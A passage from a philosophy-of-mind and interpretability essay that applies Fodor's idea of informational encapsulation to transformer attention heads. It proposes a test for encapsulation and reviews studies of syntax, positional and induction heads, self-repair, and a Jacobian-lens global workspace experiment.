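The last proposal distinguishes information a system finds for itself from information it requests from other systems. Carruthers doesn't see why this distinction should matter. Attention heads don't make requests, since earlier layers write to the residual stream whether or not later layers use the result.

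A more workable approach is to start from a hypothesis about what the component does. If a head carries the subject's grammatical number to the verb, its input is whatever marks the subject as singular or plural, and a remark about the author's wishes is outside information. The hypothesis needs its own evidence, for example from activation patching, and researchers have to settle on it before they test for encapsulation. Otherwise, they could call any head encapsulated by counting whatever affected it as part of its input.

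Psychologists are also tempted to redraw a system's boundary. This may explain the McGurk effect, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to cases where it doesn't work. For example, people who see a single flash accompanied by two beeps report two flashes, and no plausible system has the function of processing both flashes and beeps. Similarly, if an agreement head responded to a remark about the weather, nobody could plausibly claim that such remarks had always been part of its input.

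### Effects that pass through another process

Outside information can also affect a module by changing its input. Clarke (2020), in *Cognitive penetration and informational encapsulation*, imagines perception as a hierarchy of modules in which the output of one is the input to the next. A belief might alter what one module passes to another. Beliefs could then affect perception as a whole, even though every module in it was encapsulated. Similarly, an agreement head that copies "singular" because an earlier component recognised The Keys as a band could still be encapsulated.

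In *Attention and Encapsulation*, Quilty-Dunn argues that a module can remain encapsulated even when attention affects the processing inside it. Suppose that wanting an object makes it look closer. The system that estimates distance might access the desire directly, which would violate encapsulation. But the desire might only make the person attend more to the object, which strengthens the visual signal and makes the object look larger and closer. In that case, Quilty-Dunn argues, a separate process accesses the desire and then affects the distance system, which does not access the desire itself.

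Quilty-Dunn was writing about people, and applying the distinction to transformers without any limit would make encapsulation trivial again. A late head can usually use the meaning of an instruction only because earlier layers computed it and wrote it to the residual stream. One could always say that those layers accessed the instruction and merely affected the head.

On his account, attention selects and strengthens signals. It can help someone find the Dalmatian in a well-known picture that at first looks like scattered dots, but associating Dalmatians with firehouses will not make anyone see a firehouse there. A reasonable test for transformers is therefore whether information about the instruction arrives in the directions a head reads, or whether the instruction changes only the strength of what was already there, as it can through normalisation.

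Clarke repeats an example from the philosopher Fiona Macpherson that resembles such a change in strength. Betty believes she will fail an exam, the worry gives her a migraine, and the migraine makes her see flashing lights. Her belief has affected her vision, but the lights have nothing to do with exams. A head that weakens whenever a prompt is full of instructions, whatever they ask for, is affected in much the same way.

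### How much information, and over what period

In the wide-scope encapsulation that Carruthers defends, a system can use only a little information on any one occasion, but no particular item has to be off limits, as it does in Fodor's narrow-scope kind. The procedure for comparing German cities is encapsulated only in the wide sense. The same is roughly true of a head that gives 99% of its attention to five tokens out of 10,000, if those five could be anywhere in the text and about anything.

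Stokes and Bergeron argue that weakening encapsulation in this way conflicts with the core idea of a module, which is that its processing is insensitive to information elsewhere. But a narrow claim doesn't have to cover everything outside a component. It could be true and useful to say that a head responds to facts but not to instructions. The philosophers Daniel Burnston and Jonathan Cohen similarly propose that a process is modular to the extent that it is sensitive to a limited range of parameters. On their approach, a researcher would do better to list what a head responds to than to classify it simply as encapsulated or not.

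Whether a system counts as encapsulated also depends on the period considered. Philosophers call a system synchronically penetrable if present beliefs can change its processing now, and diachronically penetrable if experience can change it over time. People who wear inverting lenses gradually adjust to them, and Paul Churchland took this as evidence of diachronic penetration. Fodor replied that the adjustment happened within the perceptual system. Others allow a module's database to change. Carruthers points out that people keep learning irregular verbs, so a rule that the database must never change would exclude language, one of Fodor's standard examples of a module. Quilty-Dunn defines encapsulation as a restriction at a given moment, which is compatible with perceptual learning.

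Training a transformer is clearly diachronic, but a long prompt is harder to classify. The model that picked up a hidden grid from a long list of words seemed to be learning, although its weights didn't change. If such gradual changes counted as development, a prompt could alter a head completely without counting against encapsulation, as long as it did so gradually. It is safer to treat everything within one run as present information, and only changes to the weights as development.

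### Does influence carry through a hierarchy?

The argument that context can reach every component relies partly on a chain of influence from layer to layer. The same kind of chain is central to a dispute about the brain.

Predictive theories describe the brain as a hierarchy in which each level predicts the activity of the level below and receives a signal when the prediction is wrong. Abstract beliefs sit near the top and sensory processing near the bottom. In *Modularity and the Predictive Mind*, Drayson argues that belief need not influence all of perception just because every level influences the one beneath it, though many philosophers had concluded that it must. Weak, probabilistic influences can fade over a long chain. Today's weather influences tomorrow's, but the weather at the turn of the last century doesn't seem to influence today's, even though nobody can say when its influence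 ended. A low level of the hierarchy could therefore depend on its neighbours and still be unaffected by abstract beliefs.

Drayson concedes that this isolation may hold only in practice. High-level processes could affect the lowest ones, though this is very unlikely. Philosophers traditionally describe an encapsulated process as isolated in principle. The modules might also overlap, and their boundaries might shift. *Predictive Architectures Cannot Be Modular* (2024) rejects this attempt to reconcile modularity with prediction and concludes that if minds are predictive, they have no modules.

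Drayson's point still applies to the chain of layers in a transformer, even though information flows from early layers to late ones rather than down from beliefs to the senses. If each layer passed on half of an effect, less than a thousandth would remain after ten layers. An effect can also stop without gradually weakening, because an instruction may change one feature of a neuron's output while the next component responds only to a different feature.

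However, the residual stream makes fading less likely, because it connects distant layers directly. Quilty-Dunn notes that levels which receive information only from their neighbours are technically encapsulated, but transformer layers are not restricted in this way. Drayson's argument is therefore a good reason not to assume that context affects a head, though it gives little support for assuming the opposite.

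### A test with three conditions

None of these philosophers proposed a test for transformers. The one that follows is a new proposal that draws on their distinctions. It keeps a component's own input the same, changes a piece of information elsewhere in the context, and measures how much the component's output changes on average:

S = E[D(m(x; c), m(x; c′))]

Here x is the component's input, c and c′ are two versions of the outside information, and m is the component's output. D is the distance between the two outputs, and E means the average over many inputs and many pairs of versions. A component is encapsulated from c if

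1. the model represents c,
2. c is relevant to the component's task, and
3. S is near zero.

Suppose researchers have good evidence that an attention head carries the subject's number to the verb. They give the model "Biscuits by the door", to be followed by "is" or "are". The sentence before it is either "Our dog's name is Biscuits" or "Our dog's name is Rex". The words the head is supposed to work on are the same in both texts and look plural, but if Biscuits is the dog, the verb should be singular. In that case, as with the Müller-Lyer lines, background knowledge conflicts with appearance.

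The researchers measure the head's output along the direction that separates singular subjects from plural ones, scaled so that ordinary singular subjects average 0 and ordinary plural ones average 1. In a hypothetical result, the output is 0.95 when the dog is Rex and 0.93 when the dog is Biscuits, a difference of 0.02. They repeat this with cats called Boots, horses called Pickles and many other sentences, and S comes to 0.03. But the model's prediction switches from "are" to "is" whenever the name belongs to the animal, so some part of the model is using the information about the name while this head still marks the subject as plural. That would be good evidence that the head is encapsulated from this kind of information.

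Whether S is "near zero" has to be judged against a baseline, because distances can't be negative, so small random differences don't cancel out and S will rarely be exactly zero. Renaming the dog from Rex to Max should make no difference to the verb, so if that changes the head's output by 0.02 on average, an S of 0.03 is barely above the noise. The researchers should also change the head's own input from "Biscuits" to "Biscuit". If the output then changes by 0.9, the head is responding to its input. Without this check, a head that always produced the same output would appear perfectly encapsulated.

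#### If the model does not represent the information

A very small model might learn nothing from the sentence about the dog. S would then be near zero, but that would not show encapsulation, because the rest of the model would have no information from the sentence that the head lacked. The model would be like a person who has never measured the lines. Fodor's 1985 definition requires that at least some information available to another cognitive process be unavailable to the module.

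The switch from "are" to "is" matters in the example because it is evidence that some other process uses the name's meaning. Being able to read that meaning from the model's internal vectors would not be quite enough, because models sometimes encode information that they fail to use, as in the puzzles about words on a grid.

The researchers also need to know at which layer the information becomes available. If the model first represents that Biscuits is a dog in a layer after the head's, the head can't receive that information, so a low S doesn't show whether the head's weights would have kept it out.

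#### If the information is not relevant

Changing "It rained on Tuesday" to "It rained on Friday" should not affect a head that tracks subject-verb agreement, whether or not the head can use the day of the week. Strictly speaking, a head that cannot use the day is encapsulated from it even if the day is irrelevant to its task, because encapsulation concerns access. The relevance condition is needed because only relevant information can provide good evidence of encapsulation. If the information should change the answer and the head does not respond, the head has failed to use something that would have improved its output.

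Researchers have to judge whether information is relevant to the component's task, not the model's. An instruction to use bad grammar is relevant to which verb the model should write, but not to whether "keys" is plural. A head that carries the subject's number could therefore have full access to the instruction and still correctly leave its output unchanged. Telling the model that "Keys" is a dog's name is a better test because it changes the number the head should carry from plural to singular.

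#### If nobody measures the component

The first two conditions establish only that the model has relevant information, which would be equally true if every component were open. The model's output cannot show whether a component is encapsulated either, for the same reason that the override experiments could not. Even if the model writes "are" after reading about the dog, the head may have switched to singular and a later component may have overridden it.

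#### What a large change would mean

Suppose S is 0.7 instead. The researchers should first check the direction of the change. If the dog's name moves the output towards singular, the change makes sense given the information. If the output only gets weaker, and irrelevant sentences of the same length weaken it just as much, normalisation is a likelier explanation.

A change in the right direction could still have come through the head's input, at one of Clarke's joints. The researchers could test this by copying only the marking of number at "Biscuits" from the text about Rex into the text where Biscuits is the dog. If the head's output returns to about 0.95, an earlier component had used the name to change the input, and the head was only passing on what it received. If the output stays low, the head is using information from outside its input. The researchers would have to copy only the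 marking of number, because copying everything the head reads would restore the old output whatever the head was like, which is the trivial result of counting everything as input.

The choice of x matters too. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy thinks that high-level expectations affect low-level perception only when the sensory signal is noisy or uncertain. Similarly, a head that ignores context after a clearly plural subject like "Biscuits" might use it after "The sheep by the gate", which could mean one sheep or several. Fodor could have called that a backup process. Testing clear and ambiguous subjects separately would at least show whether the head's use of context depends on how ambiguous its own input is.

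An average can also hide rare exceptions. If one context in a thousand completely reverses the head's output, it adds only about 0.001 to S. By Samuels's reasoning, that head has access to the information but seldom uses it. Researchers should therefore search for prompts designed to produce large changes, and report the largest change they find along with the average. A failed search is evidence of a barrier but not proof, because there are far more possible prompts than anyone can try.

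## Do grammar-tracking attention heads ignore meaning?

The most direct test of encapsulation in attention heads so far is McGee and Blank's *Evidence Against Syntactic Encapsulation in Large Language Models* (2024). They looked for heads that link words by grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object, and checked whether the link weakens when a sentence makes little sense. They used two small models that were already old, GPT-2 Small and BERT-base (2018), each with 144 heads. BERT-base can attend to later words as well as earlier ones.

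McGee and Blank reasoned that if grammar is encapsulated anywhere in a transformer, it is probably in individual attention heads. The residual stream mixes all kinds of information, but a single head could learn to link words based on grammar alone.

### The experiment

"What Does BERT Look At?" (Clark et al., 2019) searched for attention heads that track grammar, using the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, with its grammatical relations labelled. For each relation, the paper scored every head by how often one word of the pair attended most to the other. A head could do fairly well at this without tracking grammar, because the object of a preposition, for example, is often two words after it ("on the table"). The paper therefore compared each head with a rule that always picks the word at the most common distance. For direct objects, BERT's best head was right 86% of the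 time, and the rule 40%.

They then wrote 50 pairs of sentences for each relation. One pair was "The guide showed the visitor a sculpture" and "The guide showed the sculpture a visitor". Both have the same grammar, but the direct object in the second is "visitor", which is an odd thing to show to a sculpture. The second sentence also contains a lure, "sculpture", which would make sense as the direct object but isn't one.

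| Model and relation | Head's score | Fixed-distance rule | Correct link weaker when implausible | Link to lure stronger when implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, direct object | 86% | 40% | yes | no |
| BERT, subject | 61% | 46% | yes | yes |
| BERT, object of preposition | 82% | 35% | yes | yes |
| BERT, indirect object | 77% | 46% | no | no |
| GPT-2, direct object | 82% | 41% | yes | yes |
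| GPT-2, subject | 67% | 49% | yes | yes |
| GPT-2, object of preposition | 77% | 35% | yes | no |

Implausible meaning weakened the correct link in six of the seven cases, even after controlling for word frequency. In the implausible sentences, the direct-object heads of both models linked the verb more strongly to the lure than to its real object.

Most of the sentences had only one possible structure, so the heads could have tracked the grammar without using meaning. McGee and Blank concluded that sensitivity to meaning is part of how these heads normally work, even when the grammar is clear.

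That conclusion is less secure for the lures in GPT-2. When the model processes "sculpture", the text so far is only "The guide showed the sculpture", where "sculpture" could well be the direct object. The grammatical evidence against that reading comes later, with "a visitor", so the head could not have ignored it. BERT has access to the whole sentence, so this explanation does not apply to its heads.

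### Plausible or just familiar?

McGee and Blank acknowledge that their plausible sentences were also more predictable. "Sculpture" probably appeared as the object of "showed" more often than "visitor" did in the training data for GPT-2 and BERT, and the heads might be responding only to that difference in frequency. McGee and Blank suggest testing sentences that are plausible but rare, such as "The guide showed the visitor a cyanotype" (an early kind of photographic print). If the heads track plausibility, the link to "cyanotype" should be stronger than its rarity would predict.

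This would help to show what the heads are sensitive to, but not where the information comes from. For Fodor's question, that matters more. A head's score for a pair of words is

score = xᵢᵀ M xⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the stream vectors at the two positions, and M is the product of the head's query and key matrices. M is part of the head's weights. If the two vectors mostly record which words are present, M can make the score high for "sculpture" with "showed" and lower for "visitor" with "showed" without using anything else in the text.

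Fodor's defenders make a similar argument about speech. When a cough replaces the "s" in "legislatures", listeners still hear the missing sound, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they may need only a language module's stored vocabulary to do this. By the same reasoning, a head that stores associations between words is drawing on its own database, so it could be encapsulated even though it would not be purely grammatical.

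Single heads do seem to learn such associations. *Plausibility Processing in Transformer Language Models* (2023) identifies 18 heads in GPT-2 Small that are particularly good at detecting whether a noun and a verb fit together. They are spread fairly evenly over the 12 layers and respond even to nouns that have no grammatical relation to the verb. This makes the Fodorian reply more credible but doesn't establish it. An early plausibility head could also pass its result to a later grammar head, which would then be using information from elsewhere.

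McGee and Blank changed the words that the head links, which are the component's own input under the three-condition test, so their sentences cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

### An experiment that would separate the two

Fodor had more trouble with the speech example of "wheel" and "peel", where the word listeners hear seems to depend on the rest of the sentence. An equivalent test for an attention head would keep the critical sentence the same and change the surrounding text to make it more or less plausible.

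Suppose the model reads "The guide showed the sculpture a visitor" after one of two introductions with the same number of tokens. In one, the museum's statues come alive at night and like to look at people. In the other, they are ordinary stone. The researchers measure how strongly the head links "visitor" and "showed". If plausibility affects the head only through stored word associations, the link should be equally strong after both introductions. If the head uses information from the introduction, the link should be stronger when the statues come alive.

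They would also need evidence that the model had incorporated the story, for example that it assigns the odd sentence a higher probability after the first introduction. GPT-2's direct-object head is a poor choice for this test because it is in one of the first few layers, where the model may not yet represent the statues as alive. BERT's head is a better choice because it is deeper, and a head from the middle of a larger model would be better still.

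A stronger link might arise because earlier layers had marked "sculpture" as a living thing, and the head processed this changed input in its usual way. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) provides a method that could help test this. It splits the match between a head's queries and keys into a few interpretable components. Researchers could use it to find out whether the story changed the part of the match that concerns grammatical role, or a separate part that concerns whether something is alive.

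### Heads that follow position

Meaning can help a model work out grammar, so training may favor grammar heads that use it. Heads that attend by position alone seem like better candidates for encapsulation. For example, a previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one, whatever that token is.

In *Round and Round We Go!*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) found heads in Gemma 7B that seem to attend purely by position, and worked out how they do it. Gemma uses rotary position encoding, which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The fastest pairs rotate by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token. When the model compares a query with a key, the rotations affect the score only through their difference, which depends on how far apart the tokens are.

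A head can use this by giving every token the same key, and a query that is the same vector turned back by one step. The query then lines up exactly with the key one position back. For the fastest pair, a perfect match might score 10. The current token and the one two positions back would each score 5.4, and the one three back would score −4.2. Further back, the rotation nears a full circle and the score rises again to 9.6, so the head also needs other pairs that turn at different speeds. Barbero and colleagues proved that such a head can put as much of its attention as required on the previous token, for texts up to any fixed length. They also found that Gemma had learned something very similar.

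If the queries and keys really are the same for every token, such a head has a learned barrier that prevents anything in the text from changing where it attends. One of Gemma's previous-token heads is in the first layer, where the vectors do not yet carry any context. A head in the last layer that always attends to the current token is a harder test, because the vectors there carry a lot of context. Its attention still appears to depend only on position. Barbero and colleagues don't know what this head is for and suggest that it may be an accident of training.

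However, only the attention pattern of a previous-token head is encapsulated. The head copies information from one position back, and in layers after the first, that information can reflect anything in the preceding text.

Not every head that looks positional is as simple as this. Another head in Gemma attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text. Tests on text without apostrophes would miss this behaviour. The evidence for purely positional heads comes from their behaviour on ordinary text and from how they use the rotations. Searching for unusual prompts that disrupt them would be a stricter test.

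GPT-2 has previous-token heads too, although it encodes position differently. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) classifies head 4.11 (layer 4, head 11) as one, based on every feature examined. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, list four others that always attend one position back. They ranked all 144 heads by how far their average output differs from the output predicted from the types of token in the text, and these four came near the bottom. The fixed attention pattern is better evidence that these heads ignore context. A low rank is not evidence of this by itself, because the ranking averages over many texts before making the comparison, and differences between texts can cancel out.

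### Heads that follow repetition

Three induction heads were in the top 20 of the same ranking. An induction head continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. If "Mrs" was followed by "Dalloway" earlier, the head finds that place when "Mrs" comes up again and raises the probability of "Dalloway".

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why this takes two layers. At first, the position of "Dalloway" holds no information about what came before it. A previous-token head in an earlier layer has to copy "Mrs" to that position. When "Mrs" appears again, the induction head attends to the position where "Mrs" was copied, and copies "Dalloway" from there.

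Adler and colleagues suggest that such circuits generally have a fixed half and a flexible half. The first head has to tag every position the same way because it runs before the model has reached the word that will make the tag useful. The second head uses the tags to find what is relevant in the current text. If this hypothesis is right, training may produce heads that ignore context because other heads can use their tags only if the tags are consistent.

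Induction heads find repetitions in the text, so they can respond to context and still be encapsulated, as long as nothing besides the repetition affects them. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) confirmed the induction heads in GPT-2 using sequences of 100 random tokens repeated once, so these heads can work on meaningless text.

Models can make verbs agree in nonsense sentences, but McGee and Blank point out that a process that works without meaning may still use meaning when it is available.

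Some induction heads clearly ignore meaning. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words or concepts. The token-copying heads are vital for copying nonsense, and the concept-copying heads for tasks such as translating a word. Ablating the token-copying heads made models paraphrase text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a "fuzzy" induction head that matches rhymes in poetry. At the word "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream" because the two words share a vowel sound.

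A simple token-matching rule also fails when a word has been followed by several different words, as "the" has in almost any text. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) studies induction heads in Qwen2.5 models that adapt their attention to such cases. Ablating all the induction heads reduced the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models to chance performance on artificial sequences and severely impaired the 3-billion-parameter model. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect. Induction heads are therefore important in newer models, but the adaptive ones use more than the last token to determine where to attend.

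The token-copying heads remain the better candidates for informational encapsulation. A fair test would keep a repeated passage the same, add a sentence elsewhere that makes copying it a mistake, and measure whether the heads' attention changes.

### A circuit that looks closed because researchers closed it

*Interpretability in the Wild* describes a circuit that includes several of these kinds of head. GPT-2 completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Early heads, including previous-token and induction heads, detect that "John" has appeared twice. Other heads then steer attention away from "John", and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

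In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues added the sentence "Mary was happy" in the middle of the text so that both names appeared twice, which should make the circuit's supposed method fail. GPT-2 still preferred the right name, but by less. The difference in score between the names fell from 3.48 to 2.12, and to 1.23 with a second extra sentence about Mary. When the researchers ran the circuit with the rest of the model replaced by average activity, the difference changed much less, from 3.12 for the original text to 2.72 with one extra sentence and 3.17 with two.

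Most heads in the isolated circuit also kept nearly the same attention patterns, barely affected by the distracting sentences. This stability isn't evidence of encapsulation, because it came from how the researchers isolated the circuit. They had cut the paths through which the second "Mary" could reach the heads that detect repetition. In the whole model, head 8.6 divided its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it attended mainly to "John". Ablating everything around a circuit can therefore create the barrier that a test for encapsulation is meant to detect.

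### Other heads make up for a missing one

Ablating a grammar head can also mislead, because the model may perform surprisingly well without it. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026) tested four heads in GPT-2 Small that attend from verbs to their subjects. One of them, head 4.3, appears to be the head McGee and Blank chose for subjects.

They used 48 sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", which could continue with "blooming" if the subject is the flower or "made" if it is the bed. They forced all four heads to attend only to the wrong noun, then measured how strongly the model still treated the right noun as the subject:

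preference = (P − P(wrong noun only)) / (P(right noun only) − P(wrong noun only))

P is the probability of the continuation that fits the correct noun, given a choice between only two continuations. The other terms are the same probability measured after the shorter texts "The bed is" and "The flower is". A preference of 1 means that the model behaves as if "flower" were the only noun, and 0 means that it behaves as if "bed" were.

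Forcing the four heads to attend to the wrong noun reduced the average preference only from 0.94 to 0.72. This drop was not reliably larger than the drop from doing the same to four random heads, though the effect was reliably larger on another measure, which used the probabilities of all possible next words. Information about the subject evidently reaches the prediction by other routes too. Even proof that these four heads ignore meaning would therefore not show that GPT-2 handles grammar without using meaning.

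One reason for such results is self-repair, in which later components compensate for a removed one. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was ablated, another often made up for part of the loss. This happened even though the models were trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and might have taught them to cope with missing parts.

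*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports, for example, that removing GPT-2's three main name movers changes the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. A backup can look irrelevant in the intact model, so the paper ranks heads by how much the effect of ablating them grows once the main heads are gone. In eight other models, the heads selected this way completed known circuits better than random heads did.

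Self-repair is usually partial. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single heads in several model families. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the score of the correct token, and removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have repaired 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's direct contribution. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from normalisation, which scales up what remains in the residual stream when a head's contribution is removed.

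### What self-repair implies about isolation

If a transformer component's output changes when another component is removed, the first is not isolated from the second. More recent work suggests a simpler explanation for this change than components detecting and compensating for each other's absence.

Some heads in GPT-2 push down whatever token the model is about to predict. When the name movers are gone, these heads have less to push against, and *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the name-mover case to two of them. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most compensation works in this way. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true. In each, one or two neurons carried over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the strength of that signal, λ, from its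 normal value of 1 through 0 to −1 (its value for the opposite answer), and measured what other units contributed:

contribution = own + γλ

If "own" is 1 and γ is −3, the unit contributes −2 in the intact model, where λ is 1, and so works against the answer. Removing the signal makes λ zero, which raises the contribution to 1. A researcher who compared only these two cases might conclude that the unit had changed its behavior to support the answer, although it follows the same rule in both. Of 81 units that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those opposed the signal. The model's weights partly predicted how strongly a unit responded.

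The dependence therefore exists before anyone removes a component, and it can be indirect. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), backup heads contributed more after researchers fully ablated a set of retrieval heads, but not when they cut only the direct connections between the retrieval heads and the backups. The backups must have been responding at least partly to changes that reached them through other components.

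Self-repair is good evidence that heads don't work independently of one another, but it is weaker evidence against encapsulation. A head that suppresses the current prediction takes that prediction as its normal input. It could respond to every change in the prediction without using any information about what caused the change, such as an instruction or a story earlier in the text.

A head could also be encapsulated even if later heads compensate when researchers remove it. Later layers cannot affect earlier ones within a forward pass, so whatever compensates for the loss of a previous-token head in layer 4, for example, cannot change what that head computes when it is present.

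## Can routine processing run unaffected by a model's reportable thoughts?

Researchers can test whether a whole ability, such as writing fluent Spanish, depends on what the model is ready to say about the text. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) by replacing "Spanish" with "French" in part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal state. When they asked which language a Spanish passage was in, the model answered French, but when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote in Spanish.

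The experiment grew out of global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 to explain consciousness. On this theory, the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel, mostly in isolation and outside awareness. A person becomes conscious of something when it enters a small shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all the processors. They can then combine their information to describe it or to solve an unfamiliar problem. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* as a commentary at Anthropic's invitation. It describes the brain's circuits for vision, language and movement as encapsulated, and suggests that the workspace evolved to connect them.

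This resembles Fodor's division between modules and central systems, but Fodor's modules have no access to the beliefs in the central systems, whereas the workspace sends its contents to every processor. A processor that uses a broadcast takes in at least that much outside information. If a language model has something like a workspace, the best candidates for encapsulation are the processes that its contents do not affect.

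### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues first needed a way to find what a model is ready to put into words, even if it may not write those words until much later. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives an example in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*. When a model reading "Michael Jordan" reaches the word "Jordan", it retrieves the fact that he played basketball, before any mention of sport in the text. "Basketball" is an unlikely next word, but the retrieved fact can affect what the model writes later.

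The Jacobian lens measures such delayed effects. Suppose someone slightly changes the vector in the residual stream at one layer and position. The vectors in the last layer will change too, both at that position and at later ones. A Jacobian is the matrix that records how much each number in the last layer changes for a small change in each number in the earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

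J(l) = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)]

Here h(l, t) is the vector at layer l and position t, and t′ is any position from t onwards. To read a vector h from layer l, they multiply it by this average matrix, normalise the result and apply the model's unembedding matrix U:

lens(h) = softmax(U × norm(J(l) × h))

The result ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly h would, in an average context, incline the model to write it now or later. The Jacobian is averaged because one from a single text would mix this general inclination with how the model uses the information in that text.

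For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The lens gives each token its own direction in the stream. There are more tokens than dimensions, so together these directions could describe almost any vector. But only a few are strongly active at once, and Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of vectors you can form by combining a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, with nonnegative weights. At any layer, the J-space part of the stream accounts for at most about a tenth of the stream's variation.

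To test whether the model uses what the lens shows, they swap two of its directions. If the stream has a coordinate of 5 along "spider" and 1 along "ant", the swap makes them 1 and 5 and leaves everything outside those two directions alone. In general, if the columns of V are the two directions, the new vector is

h(new) = h + V(σ(c) − c), where c = V⁺h

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the two coordinates c, and σ swaps them. After this swap, Sonnet 4.5 gave 6 instead of 8 as the animal's number of legs. Over 50 prompts of this kind, with replacements chosen at random, the swap produced the answer that matched the replacement 70% of the time.

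Most of what a model represents about such an unspoken step lies outside the J-space, but the small part inside has most of the effect on the answer. Gurnee and colleagues found a direction for each unspoken step without using the lens, then split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Swapping the part inside changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, and in 6% when they also held the relevant J-space coordinates fixed.

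### Reporting French while writing Spanish

The language experiment used eight short passages, none of which named its own language. The model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. In each case, the researchers swapped the passage's true language for another.

The swap changed nearly all the answers to the first two kinds of question. With "Spanish" swapped for "French", the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. It also gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as the word for "hello", and the franc instead of the peseta as the currency before the euro. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It also detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish, even though its J-space now labelled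 the surrounding text as French.

The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks, so a lack of anything to swap does not explain why the routine tasks were unaffected.

The result has something in common with the Müller-Lyer illusion. One part of the system has been set to represent the language as French, but the text is Spanish, and the process that continues the text still produces Spanish. Dehaene and Naccache mention a similar split in people, whose visual illusions affect what they see and report but not necessarily how they move their hands.

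In Pylyshyn's terms, the experiment suggests that writing Spanish is impenetrable to at least one item in the J-space. This is weaker than encapsulation because the writing process still reads the context, including every word of the passage. A written request to continue in French would presumably change the output, and information from that request would have to reach the writing process to do so.

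Even the claim of impenetrability needs qualification, because the researchers made the swap only at the question's tokens. The vectors at the passage still carried Spanish, and attention heads could read them directly while the model wrote. The writing process may have no access to the label in the J-space, or it may have access but be affected much less by one altered label than by a whole passage of Spanish.

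A stricter experiment would extend the swap to the passage and to each word the model writes. Another would use a text with few clues to its language, such as a list of names and dates, so that less evidence would conflict with the J-space label. If the model then continued in French, the label can affect the process after all.

### Where to break a line

To predict the next line break in a text with lines of roughly equal length, a model has to track how many characters it has written. Gurnee and colleagues used eleven such passages to test whether this count enters the J-space. They asked the model to continue the passage, report the length of a line, or give the first letter of that number.

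In one passage, the model correctly reported 46 characters. Numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions, and when the researchers swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties, the answer became 65. The first letter of the number also changed, from F to S. When the model only had to continue the text, it broke the line in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens and the swap had no effect.

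This null result is much less informative than the one for language. If the stream's coordinates along "forty-six" and "sixty-six" are both close to zero, swapping those coordinates barely changes the vector. The researchers had not tested whether a false count would affect the line-breaking process. To do that, they would have to add a number to the J-space while the model was choosing where to break the line.

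The experiment does show that the model can use the count without making it available for report. This matches a different one of Fodor's nine marks of a module, that the rest of the mind has little access to the module's intermediate steps. Encapsulation concerns information flowing the other way, from the rest of the mind into the module. The count is also not permanently unavailable for report, since asking about it was enough to bring it into the J-space.

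The same thing happened with grammar. The researchers gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the lens. When they asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared in the lens at three positions in the passage.

Gurnee and colleagues also report that such instructions change the contents of the J-space but cannot change how the rest of the internal state represents the text. This is closer to what Pylyshyn meant by impenetrability, because a new goal does not change how the stimulus is processed. However, a request to name the part of speech gives the model no reason to process the passage differently. Evidence of a barrier would require an instruction that made the usual representation wrong.

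### What survives when researchers remove the J-space

Swapping one item tests only one piece of information. To test the J-space more broadly, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at each position from the stream, over a narrow, medium or wide band of layers. They kept any direction whose token was among the ten most likely next words, since removing those might simply have stopped the model from giving its answer.

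The widest ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions like the one about the spider from nearly perfect to nearly zero. On ordinary text, the model's predictions changed much less. The predictions that did change often depended on an idea the model had to infer from context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

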